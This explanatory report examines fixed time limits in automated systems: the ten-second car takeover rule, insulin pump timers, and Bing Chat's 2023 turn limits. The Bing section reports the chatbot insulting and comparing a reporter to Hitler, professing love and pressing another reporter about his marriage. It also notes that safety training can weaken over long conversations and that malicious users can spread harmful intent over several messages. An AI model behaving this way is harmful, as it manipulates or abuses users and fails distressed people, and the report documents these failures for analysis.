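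The widest collection of results in the review comes from a 2019 meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, which covered 520 takeover cases. Mean takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Ten seconds is well above that average, but an average of means reveals little about slow drivers, and Liang and colleagues report that takeover times usually have a long tail on the slow side. A rule for handing over control has to work for these slow drivers, since quick drivers would manage under almost any rule.

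Drivers also respond faster when they have less time. Zhang and colleagues found that when a system allowed more time for a takeover, drivers generally took longer and performed better. Of the 28 examples Liang and colleagues tabulate, 26 come from urgent scenarios, in which drivers had at most eight seconds before a collision or were told to react as fast as possible. The short takeover times in such experiments partly reflect this urgency, so they do not show how long drivers would take if they could choose.

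Response times also varied with traffic, age and the type of alert. In one experiment, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds on average in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. In another, with little urgency, drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds if they were young and 4.33 if they were old. People watching a video responded in 2.42 seconds to a visual alert and in 1.88 seconds when the car also vibrated.

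Takeovers were faster in real cars than in simulators. In data from four manufacturers on 1,143 takeovers, mean times ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. The drivers and situations may also have differed, so this does not show that simulators exaggerate the times.

UDV's *Automated driving, Requirements for drivers* describes a study by accident researchers for the German insurers in which 60 people aged 20 to 76 drove a simulator while doing tasks of varying difficulty. After a highly distracting task, 90% had looked at the road within 3 to 4 seconds, had their hands on the wheel and their feet on the pedals within 6 to 7, and had switched off the automation within 7 to 8. Most people would therefore take back control within ten seconds, but the slowest 10% needed more than 7 or 8 seconds and would have little time to spare.

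Some drivers in a study for the UK Department for Transport needed more than ten seconds to take back control. Researchers working with University College London and Loughborough University put 97 members of the public in simulators, where they did other things while the car drove itself until roadworks or congestion prompted a planned takeover request. Nobody had told them about the ten-second rule. Many tried to take over quickly, but those who went over ten seconds were either slow to respond or put their task aside carefully first. The department concluded that this variation "raises concerns about the adequacy of the 10-second takeover period", according to the Institute of Transport Administration's *DfT concern over 10-second rule for all-lane keeping systems* (2025).

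The Institute's article does not give the share of drivers who took longer than ten seconds, which a regulator would need to know. If it was one in a hundred, the rule might be tolerable, as long as stopping on a motorway is rare and fairly safe. If it was one in five, the minimum risk manoeuvre would be routine. A late response does not have to lead to a crash. If a driver responds after eleven seconds, a car that follows the regulation will be slowing down with its hazard lights on, and the driver can still take over.

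Simulator studies can show that a handover time is too short more easily than they can show that it is long enough. According to slides from SIP-adus, a Japanese research programme on automated driving, researchers can state a minimum time below which people cannot respond, but not a time that is sufficient. A small experiment will show that nearly everybody fails at half a second, but showing that nearly everybody succeeds at ten seconds means testing a very large number of tired, distracted and elderly drivers in bad weather.

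### Why a fast takeover can be unsafe

In the British study, people using mobile phones took back manual control faster than others, but many kept using the phone as they started to drive. The department warned that these drivers might not have fully understood what the situation required them to do. Judged on takeover time alone, they would be among the best in the study.

After a transition demand, drivers have to at least get their hands and feet on the controls and work out what is happening around the car. Takeover time is a proxy for both, but it tracks physical readiness much better than understanding of the situation. Physical readiness is quick and easy to measure. Liang and colleagues cite research in which the time to reach it hardly changed between scenarios, possibly because it is mostly a reflex. Understanding the situation takes longer in heavy traffic, and a sensor in the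 steering wheel cannot detect it.

Eye-tracking data from the British study suggest that the quick drivers were missing information about the traffic around them. After a takeover request, people looked at the road ahead, the speedometer and the instrument panel, but rarely checked their mirrors. A driver who has to change lanes for roadworks needs the mirrors to see what is behind and alongside.

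The regulation partly allows for this problem. To end a transition demand by taking hold of the wheel, a driver must also pass an attentiveness check. But one sign of attention is enough, such as looking mainly at the road ahead, so a driver can pass without checking a mirror. The rule that switches off screens applies only to the car's own displays, not to handheld phones, which people in the study kept using.

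Liang and colleagues report that drivers given little time take over quickly but perform poorly, because they tend to brake or steer too hard. A warning that pushes drivers to respond sooner could therefore shorten the average takeover time while making the driving afterwards more dangerous.

### Fixed and adaptive time budgets

A fixed ten-second minimum is easy to enforce because a test engineer needs only a clock to check it. It is the same for every manufacturer, and it still applies when the car's assessment of the driver is wrong.

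The regulatory minimum easily becomes the norm, though. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) notes that Mercedes-Benz gives its drivers ten seconds, although the regulation would allow more.

The review of 100 articles concludes that no fixed time budget can suit all drivers and situations. A budget long enough for almost everyone also has drawbacks. Drivers may treat a very early request as a false alarm and ignore it. In one experiment on the interval before a takeover, drivers preferred seven seconds, while nine led them to pay more attention to their other task. Liang and colleagues describe the overall pattern as an inverted U, in which outcomes improve as the budget grows and then get worse. They do not say at how many seconds the decline begins.

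Their alternative is a budget that the car calculates for each takeover:

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

The takeover buffer is the time a driver has left to brake, steer and recover after their first conscious input. To find its best length, the 2025 study tested 57 drivers aged 18 to 72 in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. While the car drove itself at 100 km/h, they did a memory task, pressing a button whenever a blue box on the screen returned to where it had been a set number of steps earlier. Seven seconds before it would have hit an obstacle, the car requested a takeover, and the driver had to change lanes to avoid the crash. Each driver did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of difficulty in the memory task.

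With the same seven seconds to take over, drivers in denser traffic came closer to a collision, braked harder, turned the wheel further and felt that they had less time. Harder memory tasks also brought drivers closer to a collision but did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Safety and comfort were best when the buffer was about five to six seconds.

If this result applied directly to the ten-second rule, the rule would suit drivers who take over in four or five seconds. With a buffer of 5.5 seconds, a driver who needs two seconds would get 7.5, and one who needs eight would get 13.5. But the experiment measured time until a crash, while the regulation's ten seconds run until the car may start to stop. A real car with a working system is usually not heading for a collision when the ten seconds run out.

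Another problem is that the researchers did not assign the buffers. Every request came seven seconds before the obstacle, so a driver with a buffer of five to six seconds had taken over within one or two. Such drivers may do better because they are alert or skilled, or because the situation was easy. The study therefore shows that long buffers were associated with good takeovers, but not that a slow driver would do as well with a later deadline. An earlier experiment did give people different intervals, from three to six seconds. They preferred four, and everybody completed the takeover at every interval.

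An adaptive system also depends on predicting the driver's response time correctly. If the car expects a driver to respond in three seconds and the driver needs nine, a buffer of 5.5 seconds is not enough, and a fixed ten seconds would have been better. Even when the car correctly predicts that a driver needs more time, it can provide that time only by recognising the problem earlier. At 130 km/h, giving the driver five more seconds means recognising the problem 181 metres sooner.

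The car can gain some time by slowing down, which the regulation allows during a transition demand. It covers 361 metres in ten seconds at 130 km/h, but takes 13 seconds at 100 km/h. The regulation also allows a longer wait for a driver who seems likely to be slow, but it forbids stopping sooner because the driver is likely to be quick, except after a severe failure. A sensible compromise would keep ten seconds as the minimum and let cars add time when there is reason to, so that a bad prediction could never leave a driver with less.

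### Safety cases instead of a single number

Compliance with the ten-second rule doesn't show how often handovers go wrong. Suppose a manufacturer's cars issue a million transition demands a year, and drivers fail to respond to 1% of them within ten seconds. Even if every car waits the required ten seconds, cars will begin stopping on motorways 10,000 times a year. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many of those cars reach a hard shoulder and how often other vehicles hit the rest, which a test of the waiting time doesn't measure.

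A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. To make one for a handover, a manufacturer would have to state who the drivers are and what they may do while the car drives. It would also have to show how their takeover times are distributed, including the slowest, and estimate the risk when nobody responds. The argument could include a ten-second limit, but the manufacturer would have to explain why ten seconds is enough for that particular car on the roads where it will be used.

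Parts of Regulation 157 already rely on evidence from the manufacturer. Each transition demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe return to manual driving, and manufacturers must show the approval authority how their systems meet this requirement. For driver monitoring, manufacturers must justify their choice of checks and time intervals with documented evidence. No interval may exceed 30 seconds, which limits the damage if the evidence is poor.

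The UN's new regulation on automated driving systems, No. 185, makes the safety case, a manufacturer's argument that its system is safe, central to approval. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) describes the version finished in June 2026, which includes late changes to the rules on what a system does when it can no longer drive. Relying on safety cases suits a technology that differs widely between manufacturers, but it makes the approval authorities' job harder because they need enough expertise to find weaknesses in an argument written by a company that wants to sell the car. Authorities in two countries may also accept different evidence for the same kind of handover.

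The experts responsible for the new regulation already plan at least two rounds of amendments. According to their request for authorisation on GlobalAutoRegs, they would also write a "statement of technical rationale and justification". If the drafters of Regulation 157 had published such a statement for the ten-second period, the countries that raised the speed limit to 130 km/h could have checked whether the original reasons still applied.

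## Insulin pumps that leave automatic mode after a set number of hours

An automated car checks whether its driver is awake before it hands over control, but an automated insulin pump has to work while its wearer sleeps, so a timer can end automatic dosing in the middle of the night. The pump then keeps delivering insulin on a schedule the wearer programmed, but no longer adjusts the dose to each new glucose reading.

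### How the pump sets the dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too much insulin causes low blood glucose (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and, rarely, death. Too little causes high glucose and eventually ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood.

A hybrid closed-loop pump uses a sensor under the wearer's skin to measure glucose every five minutes. An algorithm calculates from the readings how much background insulin the wearer needs, and the pump delivers it automatically through a thin tube. The system is "hybrid" because the wearer still has to program an extra dose, or bolus, at meals, according to *Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery Systems*.

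Medtronic released the first pump of this kind, the MiniMed 670G, in 2016. Its automatic mode raises, lowers or stops the background dose to bring glucose towards 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), within a target range of 70 to 180. In manual mode, the pump follows the wearer's schedule, and the wearer can turn on an option that suspends insulin when glucose is low or about to be.

### The steps from automatic to manual mode

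Innolitics' *MiniMed 670G System*, a copy of the US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 summary of the evidence on the pump, describes a state between automatic and manual mode called Safe Basal. The pump enters it when the wearer seems to be getting too much or too little background insulin, when the sensor seems faulty or disagrees with a blood test, or when no reading has arrived for more than five minutes. The pump then delivers insulin at a steady rate, which gives the wearer time to fix the problem. If the problem remains after 90 minutes, the pump switches to manual mode.

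The description of Safe Basal does not specify how many hours of unusually high or low delivery trigger it, but these timers are explicit in the 670G's successor, the 780G. Innolitics' *MiniMed 780G System* records that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved one version in August 2025. That version requests a blood test after seven hours at its maximum background rate, or after three to six hours at its minimum rate, depending on why delivery is so low. It then delivers a fixed rate for up to four hours and enters manual mode if nobody responds. The pump can therefore take 11 hours to go from the start of maximum delivery to manual mode.

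The four-hour limit also applies when sensor readings stop, a situation in which the 670G allowed only 90 minutes.

Medtronic's *Exiting Auto Mode* lists alarms that make the 670G leave automatic mode independently of these timers, including one for very high glucose and one for blocked insulin flow. These alarms respond to something the pump has measured, while hours at the maximum or minimum rate are a proxy for faults it cannot detect directly.

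### What hours at the maximum or minimum can hide

If a pump has delivered the maximum insulin allowed for hours and the glucose readings are still high, the insulin may not be reaching the body. For example, the tube may have slipped out of the skin and be leaking without being blocked. Or the sensor may be reading too high, and the pump has been giving too much insulin. These faults call for opposite responses, but a fingertip blood glucose test can usually be used to distinguish them.

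| Delivery over the past hours | Blood test shows high glucose | Blood test shows normal or low glucose |
|---|---|---|
| At the maximum | Insulin may not be reaching the body, or the wearer needs more than the limit allows | The sensor may be reading too high, so the wearer may be getting too much insulin |
| At the minimum | The sensor may be reading too low, so the wearer may be getting too little insulin | The pump may be right to hold back, and a wearer with low glucose needs sugar |

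A blood test is valuable here because the pump's other safeguards depend on the same sensor. If the sensor reads 180 mg/dL when the true value is 60, the low-glucose alarm will not sound.

However, how soon such a fault causes harm depends on how much extra insulin the pump delivers. Suppose a wearer's true glucose is 150 mg/dL, each unit of insulin lowers it by 50, and a sensor that reads too high makes the pump deliver one unit an hour more than the wearer needs. The pump would take about an hour and a half to deliver the 1.6 extra units that bring glucose down to 70. If the excess is only a quarter of a unit an hour, it would take nearly six and a half hours. Insulin takes time to act, so glucose falls somewhat later. A seven-hour timer would be far too late in the first case but might be just in time in the second.

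### Evidence for the chosen hours

Evidence does support one of the 670G's time limits, the two-hour maximum for each insulin suspension in manual mode. The FDA had evidence from an earlier Medtronic pump that a two-hour suspension is unlikely to cause clinically significant ketoacidosis, even if the pump suspends by mistake when glucose is normal or high. This evidence does not show that three hours would be dangerous. The limit also has a drawback, because insulin delivery resumes after two hours even if glucose is still low.

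The FDA's description of Safe Basal explains the purpose of the 90-minute limit but not why Medtronic chose 90 minutes over 60 or 120. A different closed-loop system, described in the trial protocol *Assessing the effectiveness of a 3-month day-and-night home closed-loop control*, returns to preprogrammed delivery within 30 minutes of losing its sensor readings, to limit both underdosing and overdosing. Three systems therefore allow 30 minutes, 90 minutes and four hours for much the same problem.

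The 780G's four-hour limit, the longest of these, is easier to defend than its length suggests, because the pump spends that time delivering a cautious fixed rate. It calculates this rate from the wearer's past insulin use to keep the risk of low glucose small. The longer limit also lets a wearer replace a sensor without leaving automatic mode, provided the new one finishes warming up within four hours of the last reading. With a 90-minute limit, the pump would leave automatic mode during any replacement that took longer than that. Medtronic may have lengthened the limit for this convenience, which doesn't show when the fixed rate becomes dangerous.

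### How much people use automatic mode

In trials, people used the 670G's automatic mode most of the time. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months, and half of them used automatic mode at least 81% of the time. None of the 105 had severe hypoglycaemia.

Use of automatic mode can fall once families manage on their own. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* covers 71 children who started hybrid closed-loop treatment, probably with the 670G, since the study uses Medtronic's term "auto mode". Average time in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 69% at three months and 63% at six months. Six children gave it up within six months and four more gave it up later, a total of 14%.

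Sensor use fell less, from 85% at four weeks to 79% at six months, so the gap between sensor use and automatic mode grew from 7 to 16 percentage points. Children spent a growing part of the day wearing a sensor but dosing manually. Timers may have caused some of this, but children or parents may also have switched automatic mode off, and these figures don't distinguish between the two causes.

Use of automatic mode does not always decline. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* (Petrovski, Al Khalaf and colleagues, 2020) found that children in Qatar who had switched from injections still used automatic mode 85.6% of the time after a year, and none had dropped out. They had started the 670G with ten days of structured training, according to *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system*, the report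 on their first three months. About a fifth of eligible candidates did not consent to the study, so those who took part may have been unusually motivated. Still, their pumps had the same timers as other 670Gs, which suggests that training and support have a large effect on whether people can tolerate the timers.

### Why people leave automatic mode less with the 780G

*Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports the main trial, in adolescents and adults, of the technology in the 780G. Participants spent more than 94% of their time in automatic mode and left it an average of 1.2 times a week (1.6 for adolescents and 1.1 for adults).

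Of the 1.2 weekly exits, 0.3 happened because the user switched automatic mode off. Another 0.3 happened when Safe Basal timed out because nobody had calibrated the sensor with a blood test, and 0.2 when it timed out because the sensor had expired. Missed upkeep therefore accounted for about 40% of exits. Long spells at maximum or minimum delivery were not among the three most common reasons.

Smaller studies of the 780G also found heavy use of automatic mode. In *Impact on glucometric variables and quality of life*, 28 children and adolescents were in automatic mode 99.82% of the time soon after starting it. *Long‐term use of Minimed™ 780G in children and adolescents* found fewer low-glucose events, more time in the target range, and improvements in glucose readings that lasted for two years.

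The longer timers can't be credited with all of this, because Medtronic also changed the algorithm and the sensor. According to *The use of automated insulin delivery around physical activity and exercise*, the 780G automatically gives correction boluses when background delivery is at its maximum and the glucose reading is still above 6.7 millimoles per litre, or about 120 mg/dL. If these boluses bring glucose down sooner, the pump spends less time at its maximum and reaches the timer's limit less often, however long that limit is.

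The sensor probably affects exits even more. *Automated Insulin Delivery (AID) Systems* explains that the 780G works with an older sensor that needs calibration every 12 hours and with a newer one, the Guardian 4, that needs none. A sensor that needs no calibration removes the cause of a quarter of the exits in the main trial (0.3 of 1.2 per week) without changing a timer.

The most direct comparison of the two generations is the FLAIR trial, which *New closed-loop insulin systems* reviews. Adolescents and young adults spent more time in the target range with the newer system than with the 670G, spent about the same time with low glucose, and had fewer alerts. But FLAIR compared complete systems, so it did not isolate the effect of the timers. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* for a later version of the 780G describes new calculations for correction boluses and for the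 pump's daily adaptation to its user, so results from different years may come from different algorithms.

Pump histories could show how many exits from automatic mode the longer limit prevents, which is part of the timers' effect. On a 780G, every fixed-rate period that lasts between 90 minutes and four hours and ends with a return to automatic dosing would have led to an exit under the old limit. Counting these periods would isolate the effect of the longer limit, because the algorithm, sensor and users would be the same.

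The safety record is good, but it cannot show whether a limit of seven hours or four is safe. The main trial of the newer system recorded no ketoacidosis in more than 20,229 days of use. That is about 55 years of use by one person, so the 95% upper bound on the rate is still about 5 cases per 100 people a year. A trial of this size could not detect whether a timer slightly raised or lowered the rate of such a rare event.

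### When the wearer is asleep

About a quarter of the exits in that trial happened overnight, which at 1.2 exits a week is roughly 16 nights a year for each person. The effect of an overnight exit depends on what was wrong.

If the sensor has expired or lost its signal, the automation has no glucose readings to work from. The timer only sets how long the pump delivers its cautious fixed rate before it switches to the wearer's own schedule. That schedule may be out of date, and the 780G warns the wearer if the schedule would deliver much more insulin than usual. An option to suspend insulin at low glucose also can't work without readings.

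The longer limit matters most when the signal comes back. Suppose a sensor stops sending readings at 11 p.m. and recovers at 1 a.m. A 670G would enter manual mode at about 12:35 a.m. and stay there until somebody took a blood test and restarted automatic mode. If that didn't happen until 7 a.m., a two-hour fault would have led to more than six hours of manual dosing. A 780G would still be delivering its fixed rate at 1 a.m. and could resume automatic dosing by itself.

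After long delivery at the maximum or minimum, the sensor is still sending readings, and the timer may interrupt a controller that is working properly. A feverish wearer may need the maximum dose all night. If nobody does the requested blood test, the pump falls back to a cautious rate, and the wearer gets less insulin just when they need more. But if the sensor is reading too high, the same reduction could prevent a seizure. The timer triggers the same exit in both cases, so its value depends on how often each occurs and how often the wearer wakes up to do the test, neither of which can be learned from a count of exits.

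Alarms can wake the wearer. On the 780G, an unanswered request for a blood test can escalate to a siren after ten minutes. The siren makes it more likely that somebody finds a fault, but people who lose sleep to false alarms have a reason to stop using automatic mode altogether.

Quitting automatic mode reduces time in the target range far more than a single exit does. In the trial of 105 children, time in range rose from 56.2% in manual mode to 65.0% after they started automatic mode, a gain of about two hours a day. If the gain is lost in proportion to the time spent in manual mode, a six-hour exit takes away about half an hour in range, while a child who quits loses about two hours every day. The trial had no control group, so part of the gain may have come from the extra attention the children received. Even so, a timer that catches an occasional fault could do more harm than good if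 its alarms lead many people to stop using the system.

The pump can stay in automatic mode while the user does a blood test to check for a faulty sensor. The question of leaving that mode arises only when nobody responds to the request for a test, and the lack of response is good evidence that the person who would have to take over is asleep or not paying attention.

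## Bing Chat's five-turn limit and what long conversations do to chatbots

In February 2023, Microsoft limited every conversation with its Bing chatbot to five turns, whether the user wanted a recipe or was trying to provoke the bot. An insulin pump's timers, by contrast, respond to something the pump has measured, such as hours of delivery at the maximum rate. Microsoft introduced the limit because long conversations had produced hostile replies, but it justified the number five with figures on how many turns people normally used.

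### Ten days from launch to limit

Microsoft opened the new Bing to a limited group of testers on 7 February 2023. It combined web search with a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next words. Testers were soon sharing bizarre replies. NBC DFW's *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler* reports that, in a long conversation with an Associated Press reporter, the chatbot denied its past mistakes, compared the reporter to Hitler and claimed to have evidence tying him to a murder. WHYY's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some 'crazy and unhinged things'* (2023) describes another conversation, in which the chatbot professed love for the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose and insisted that he did not love his spouse.

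On 15 February, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* that the trouble arose in sessions of "15 or more questions". It suspected that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes copied the tone of the user's messages. Microsoft thought most people would never see the second problem because it took a lot of prompting.

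Microsoft announced the limit two days later in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. Users could have five turns in a session and 50 in a day. After the fifth turn, they had to start a new topic by clicking a broom icon, which cleared the conversation.

### What the usage figures support

When Microsoft introduced the limit, it said that the "vast majority" of users found their answers within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. These figures show how few people the limit would interrupt, but they don't measure how often replies went wrong at any given turn.

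If trouble began at 15 questions, a limit of five left a margin of ten turns, and a limit of 14 would also have worked. But the Associated Press found that the chatbot responded defensively after "just a handful of questions" about its past mistakes, so five turns may have left no margin on that subject.

The figures are also ambiguous. *Microsoft Is Now Limiting Bing Chat Questions* (Comeau, 2023) cites a Microsoft spokesperson as saying that 90% of chats had fewer than 15 messages. Microsoft had defined a turn as a question plus a reply, but had not said what counted as a message. If Bing's replies count, 15 messages are seven or eight turns. If only the user's messages count, one chat in ten reached the length at which Microsoft reported trouble.

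Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, put the number of testers at about a million and called the bad cases "literally a handful". Even if each tester had held only one chat, the 1% that were long would have come to about 10,000 conversations. Perhaps most of those went fine, or most people who had a strange one didn't tell anybody.

### From five turns to thirty

Users asked for longer chats, and Microsoft began raising the limit four days after setting it.

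| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| 8 March | 8, then 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| Later in March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* cited user feedback and, again, usage as reasons for the first increase. Microsoft said six turns would allow the vast majority of users their "natural daily use".

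Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, gave the closest thing to a safety reason around 24 February. Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023) quotes him saying that a new tagging system was in place and that a new prompt was needed before the turn limit could rise. The tags may have addressed the first suspected cause. gHacks' *Microsoft increases Bing Chat turns to 200/20 per day* explains that in long chats the model sometimes could not distinguish between its own answers, the search results and the user's messages.

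Later explanations were vaguer. On 8 March, Parakhin said that a limit of eight turns "seems to be holding up fine" (Endicott, *Bing Chat limits have been raised to 10 chats per session*). Mehdi announced a limit of ten turns the same day, citing progress with "quality of experience" (Digital Trends, 2023). Two weeks later, Parakhin wanted to fix unexplained delays in Bing's replies before relaxing the limits further (Search Engine Roundtable, *Microsoft To Relax Bing Chat Limits On Balanced Mode Before Other Modes*, 2023).

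Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns* (2023) reproduces the announcement of the 30-turn limit, which just called the increase "good news". Microsoft's release notes added that users could reopen and continue conversations that had hit the old 20-turn limit. If the model became unreliable after 20 turns, those conversations should have stayed closed. Microsoft may have improved the system enough by then to make this safe, but its announcements of 21 February, 8 March and 1 June contain no figures on how often long chats went wrong.

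The limits look like round figures rather than calculated ones. In five of the table's seven rows, the daily limit is exactly ten times the session limit. In March, Microsoft raised the session limit above 15 questions, the point at which it had originally said problems began, without publishing a new estimate.

By September 2023, some users wanted 40 or 50 turns. Parakhin replied, "Nobody hits 30, like, seriously" (OnMSFT, *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30*, 2023). He described the limit as mostly a way to slow down bots and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed topics. Yet a Microsoft document from February 2024 still listed the turn limit as a remedy for "conversational drift", its term for repetitive or off-tone replies in long chats. Two months later, Microsoft (2024) removed the limits on turns and daily chats for paying business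 customers and presented this as a product benefit, along with priority access to a newer model.

### Whether hostile replies depend on length

A long conversation could plausibly get steadily worse because the model's earlier replies became part of its next input. On every turn, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), the system sent the model the user's new message, the recent conversation history, a set of standing instructions and the top search results. Once an argument started, each hostile message gave the model more hostile text to continue. Twenty turns of holiday planning would not have the same effect, so under this explanation the number of turns is only a proxy for the conversation's content.

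Roose's conversation fits that account. When he changed the subject and asked for help buying a rake, the chatbot gave a sensible list of things to consider, then went back to declaring its love for him. A model that had simply broken down at a certain length could not have answered the question about the rake.

Microsoft did not publish the rate of hostile replies by turn. Even that rate could have been misleading, because people who stay for long conversations differ from people who leave early. Suppose that in 10 of every 1,000 sessions the user is trying to provoke the chatbot, that each turn in those sessions has a 10% chance of producing a hostile reply, and that nobody else ever gets one. On the first turn, Microsoft would record about one hostile reply in 1,000 sessions. If all 10 provokers but only 40 other users are still chatting on turn 20, it would record about one in 50, a rate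 twenty times higher, even though no user's risk has changed.

If that were the whole explanation, the session limit would have achieved very little. A user who spent all 50 daily turns provoking the chatbot would get about five hostile replies, whether in one session of 50 turns or ten sessions of five. But if each hostile reply makes the next one more likely, ten short sessions would produce fewer hostile replies than one long session.

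The events after 17 February do not show which is right, because Microsoft changed other things at about the same time. WHYY reports that the chatbot also began answering many questions with a stock refusal to continue, which would have reduced the number of hostile replies at any session length.

### Accuracy falls at the second turn

Researchers have measured much more carefully how several turns affect accuracy. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 600 tasks, which included writing code, querying databases and solving school maths problems. The models received each task either in one message or from a simulated user who revealed at most one piece per turn. The researchers ran each version ten times, for more than 200,000 conversations in all.

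One of their problems is about a boy, Jay, who makes 20 snowballs an hour and wants 60, while 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that has all the facts can work out that he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. If the user mentions the melting last, the model may already have answered three hours and has to abandon that answer. Laban and colleagues found that models often answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions and then rely too much on their own wrong attempts.

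Spreading a task over several turns reduced the average score by 39%. Stronger models did about as badly, with GPT-4.1 losing 38% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 35%. When the user put the same pieces into one message as a list, models kept 95% of their original score, so the rewording caused little of the drop. The models became much less consistent but lost little ability. Their scores in the best tenth of runs fell by only 16%, while the gap between good and bad runs more than doubled.

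To find out whether more turns make the problem worse, Laban and colleagues split each of 31 tasks into anywhere from two to eight pieces. They tested GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o-mini. Both models became much less reliable with two pieces, and finer splitting made little further difference. The sudden decline therefore came at the second turn, with no similar drop at five turns or fifteen.

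The important change when information arrives in two pieces instead of one is that the model can answer before it has all of it. This does not mark a safe conversation length. A five-turn limit would not prevent early answers, and a one-turn limit would help only users who remembered to include everything.

The amount of text may also matter. Longer replies tended to contain more assumptions, and the two reasoning models in the test, which wrote replies about a third longer than the others, saw their performance drop just as much. But the experiment did not vary the amount of text separately from how users revealed the task, so it cannot show how much each contributes.

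In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the decline to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to lost ability. They report that a method for closing this gap significantly reduces the decline across a range of models. Their explanation fits the small loss in the best runs, and it further suggests that the number of turns is a proxy, here for missing information. The 39% drop was measured on models from early 2025 with simulated users, so it is a poor guide to how much accuracy a current chatbot loses. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder than theirs, because their simulated users always supplied everything the model needed by the end.

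### Safeguards in long conversations

In August 2025, OpenAI wrote that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"* quotes the statement in an account of a lawsuit over a teenager's death. OpenAI gave the example of a user who mentions suicidal intent. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first, but "after many messages over a long period of time" it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

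As a conversation grows, the model has more text to respond to, and its training can have less influence on each reply, even though the conversation does not retrain it. OpenAI's statement is good evidence that the risk can rise with length, since the company had no incentive to exaggerate it. But the statement gives no number of messages or failure rate, so nobody could derive a turn limit from it.

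Deliberate misuse is another reason to worry about long conversations. *A Survey of LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that malicious users can hide a harmful purpose by spreading it over several messages. A five-turn limit makes this somewhat harder, but it doesn't stop a user who needs only four messages.

OpenAI's later safety updates, described in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), look for subtle or changing signs of risk as a conversation develops and do not depend on counting turns. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI Improves ChatGPT to Recognize Harmful Intent Over Time* reports that safe responses on one model, GPT-5.5 Instant, improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. If these are relative gains, the share of responses that remain unsafe depends on the starting point. A 39% improvement could mean going from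 50% safe responses to about 70%, or from 70% to about 97%.

### What clearing a conversation resets

When a Bing user clicked the broom icon, the next message went to the model without the old conversation history, but the model, its standing instructions and the user stayed the same. The day after a hostile exchange with Bing, the Associated Press questioned it again, apparently in a new session. The chatbot's reply denied any memory of the earlier conversation but was still defensive, calling the criticism "unfair and inaccurate" and telling the reporters not to "cherry-pick the negative examples".

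Search results could also bring back material that a user had cleared with the broom icon. The original argument began over news coverage of Bing's mistakes. If a user raised that subject in a new session, Bing might run a search and find the same articles, or new ones about its hostile replies.

Laban and colleagues' results give some idea of how much a fresh start helps. In one test, the simulated user repeated every piece of the task in a final message. The table compares average scores on four tasks.

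| How the model received the task | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| All pieces in one message, in a new conversation | 91% | 84% |
| One piece per turn, then all repeated at the end | 77% | 67% |
| One piece per turn | 59% | 50% |

Repeating everything recovered about half of the loss. Starting again with a complete message scored higher still, by 14 points for GPT-4o and 18 for GPT-4o-mini, because the model had no earlier wrong answers to rely on. A forced reset can therefore improve accuracy, provided that the user writes out the whole request again and not just the latest detail.

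A reset is less complete if the chatbot stores notes about the user, because a wrong assumption can survive in them. Reopening a saved conversation, as Bing allowed from June 2023, brings back the whole history.

But clearing the history can be dangerous too. Suppose a user mentions suicidal thoughts on the third turn, the session ends on the fifth, and the user then asks which medicines are risky to combine. With the history cleared and no stored notes, the model cannot connect the question to the earlier message. The reset may restore the safeguards to full strength, but it also removes the information that should trigger them. Microsoft did not have to deal with this trade-off explicitly because it designed Bing's limit to prevent odd replies, but anyone designing a limit for distressed users would have to.

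### The limit as a stopgap

In mid-February 2023, Microsoft had ten days of public use to learn from, and it had two suspected causes but no quick fix for either. It could introduce a turn limit almost at once and reverse it just as easily. The limit did not require software that could recognise a conversation going wrong, and it stopped arguments from escalating for hours. According to Fortune (2023), Microsoft was also considering tools to restart a conversation or adjust the chatbot's tone, but users would have had to choose to use them. With so little known, it was reasonable to choose a number that inconvenienced few people.

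Raising the limit in small steps was sensible as well. Each step exposed users to slightly longer conversations, and Microsoft could go back if the replies got worse. But the value of this as a test depended on how well Microsoft recorded bad replies at each step, and the public learned only that things were "holding up fine".

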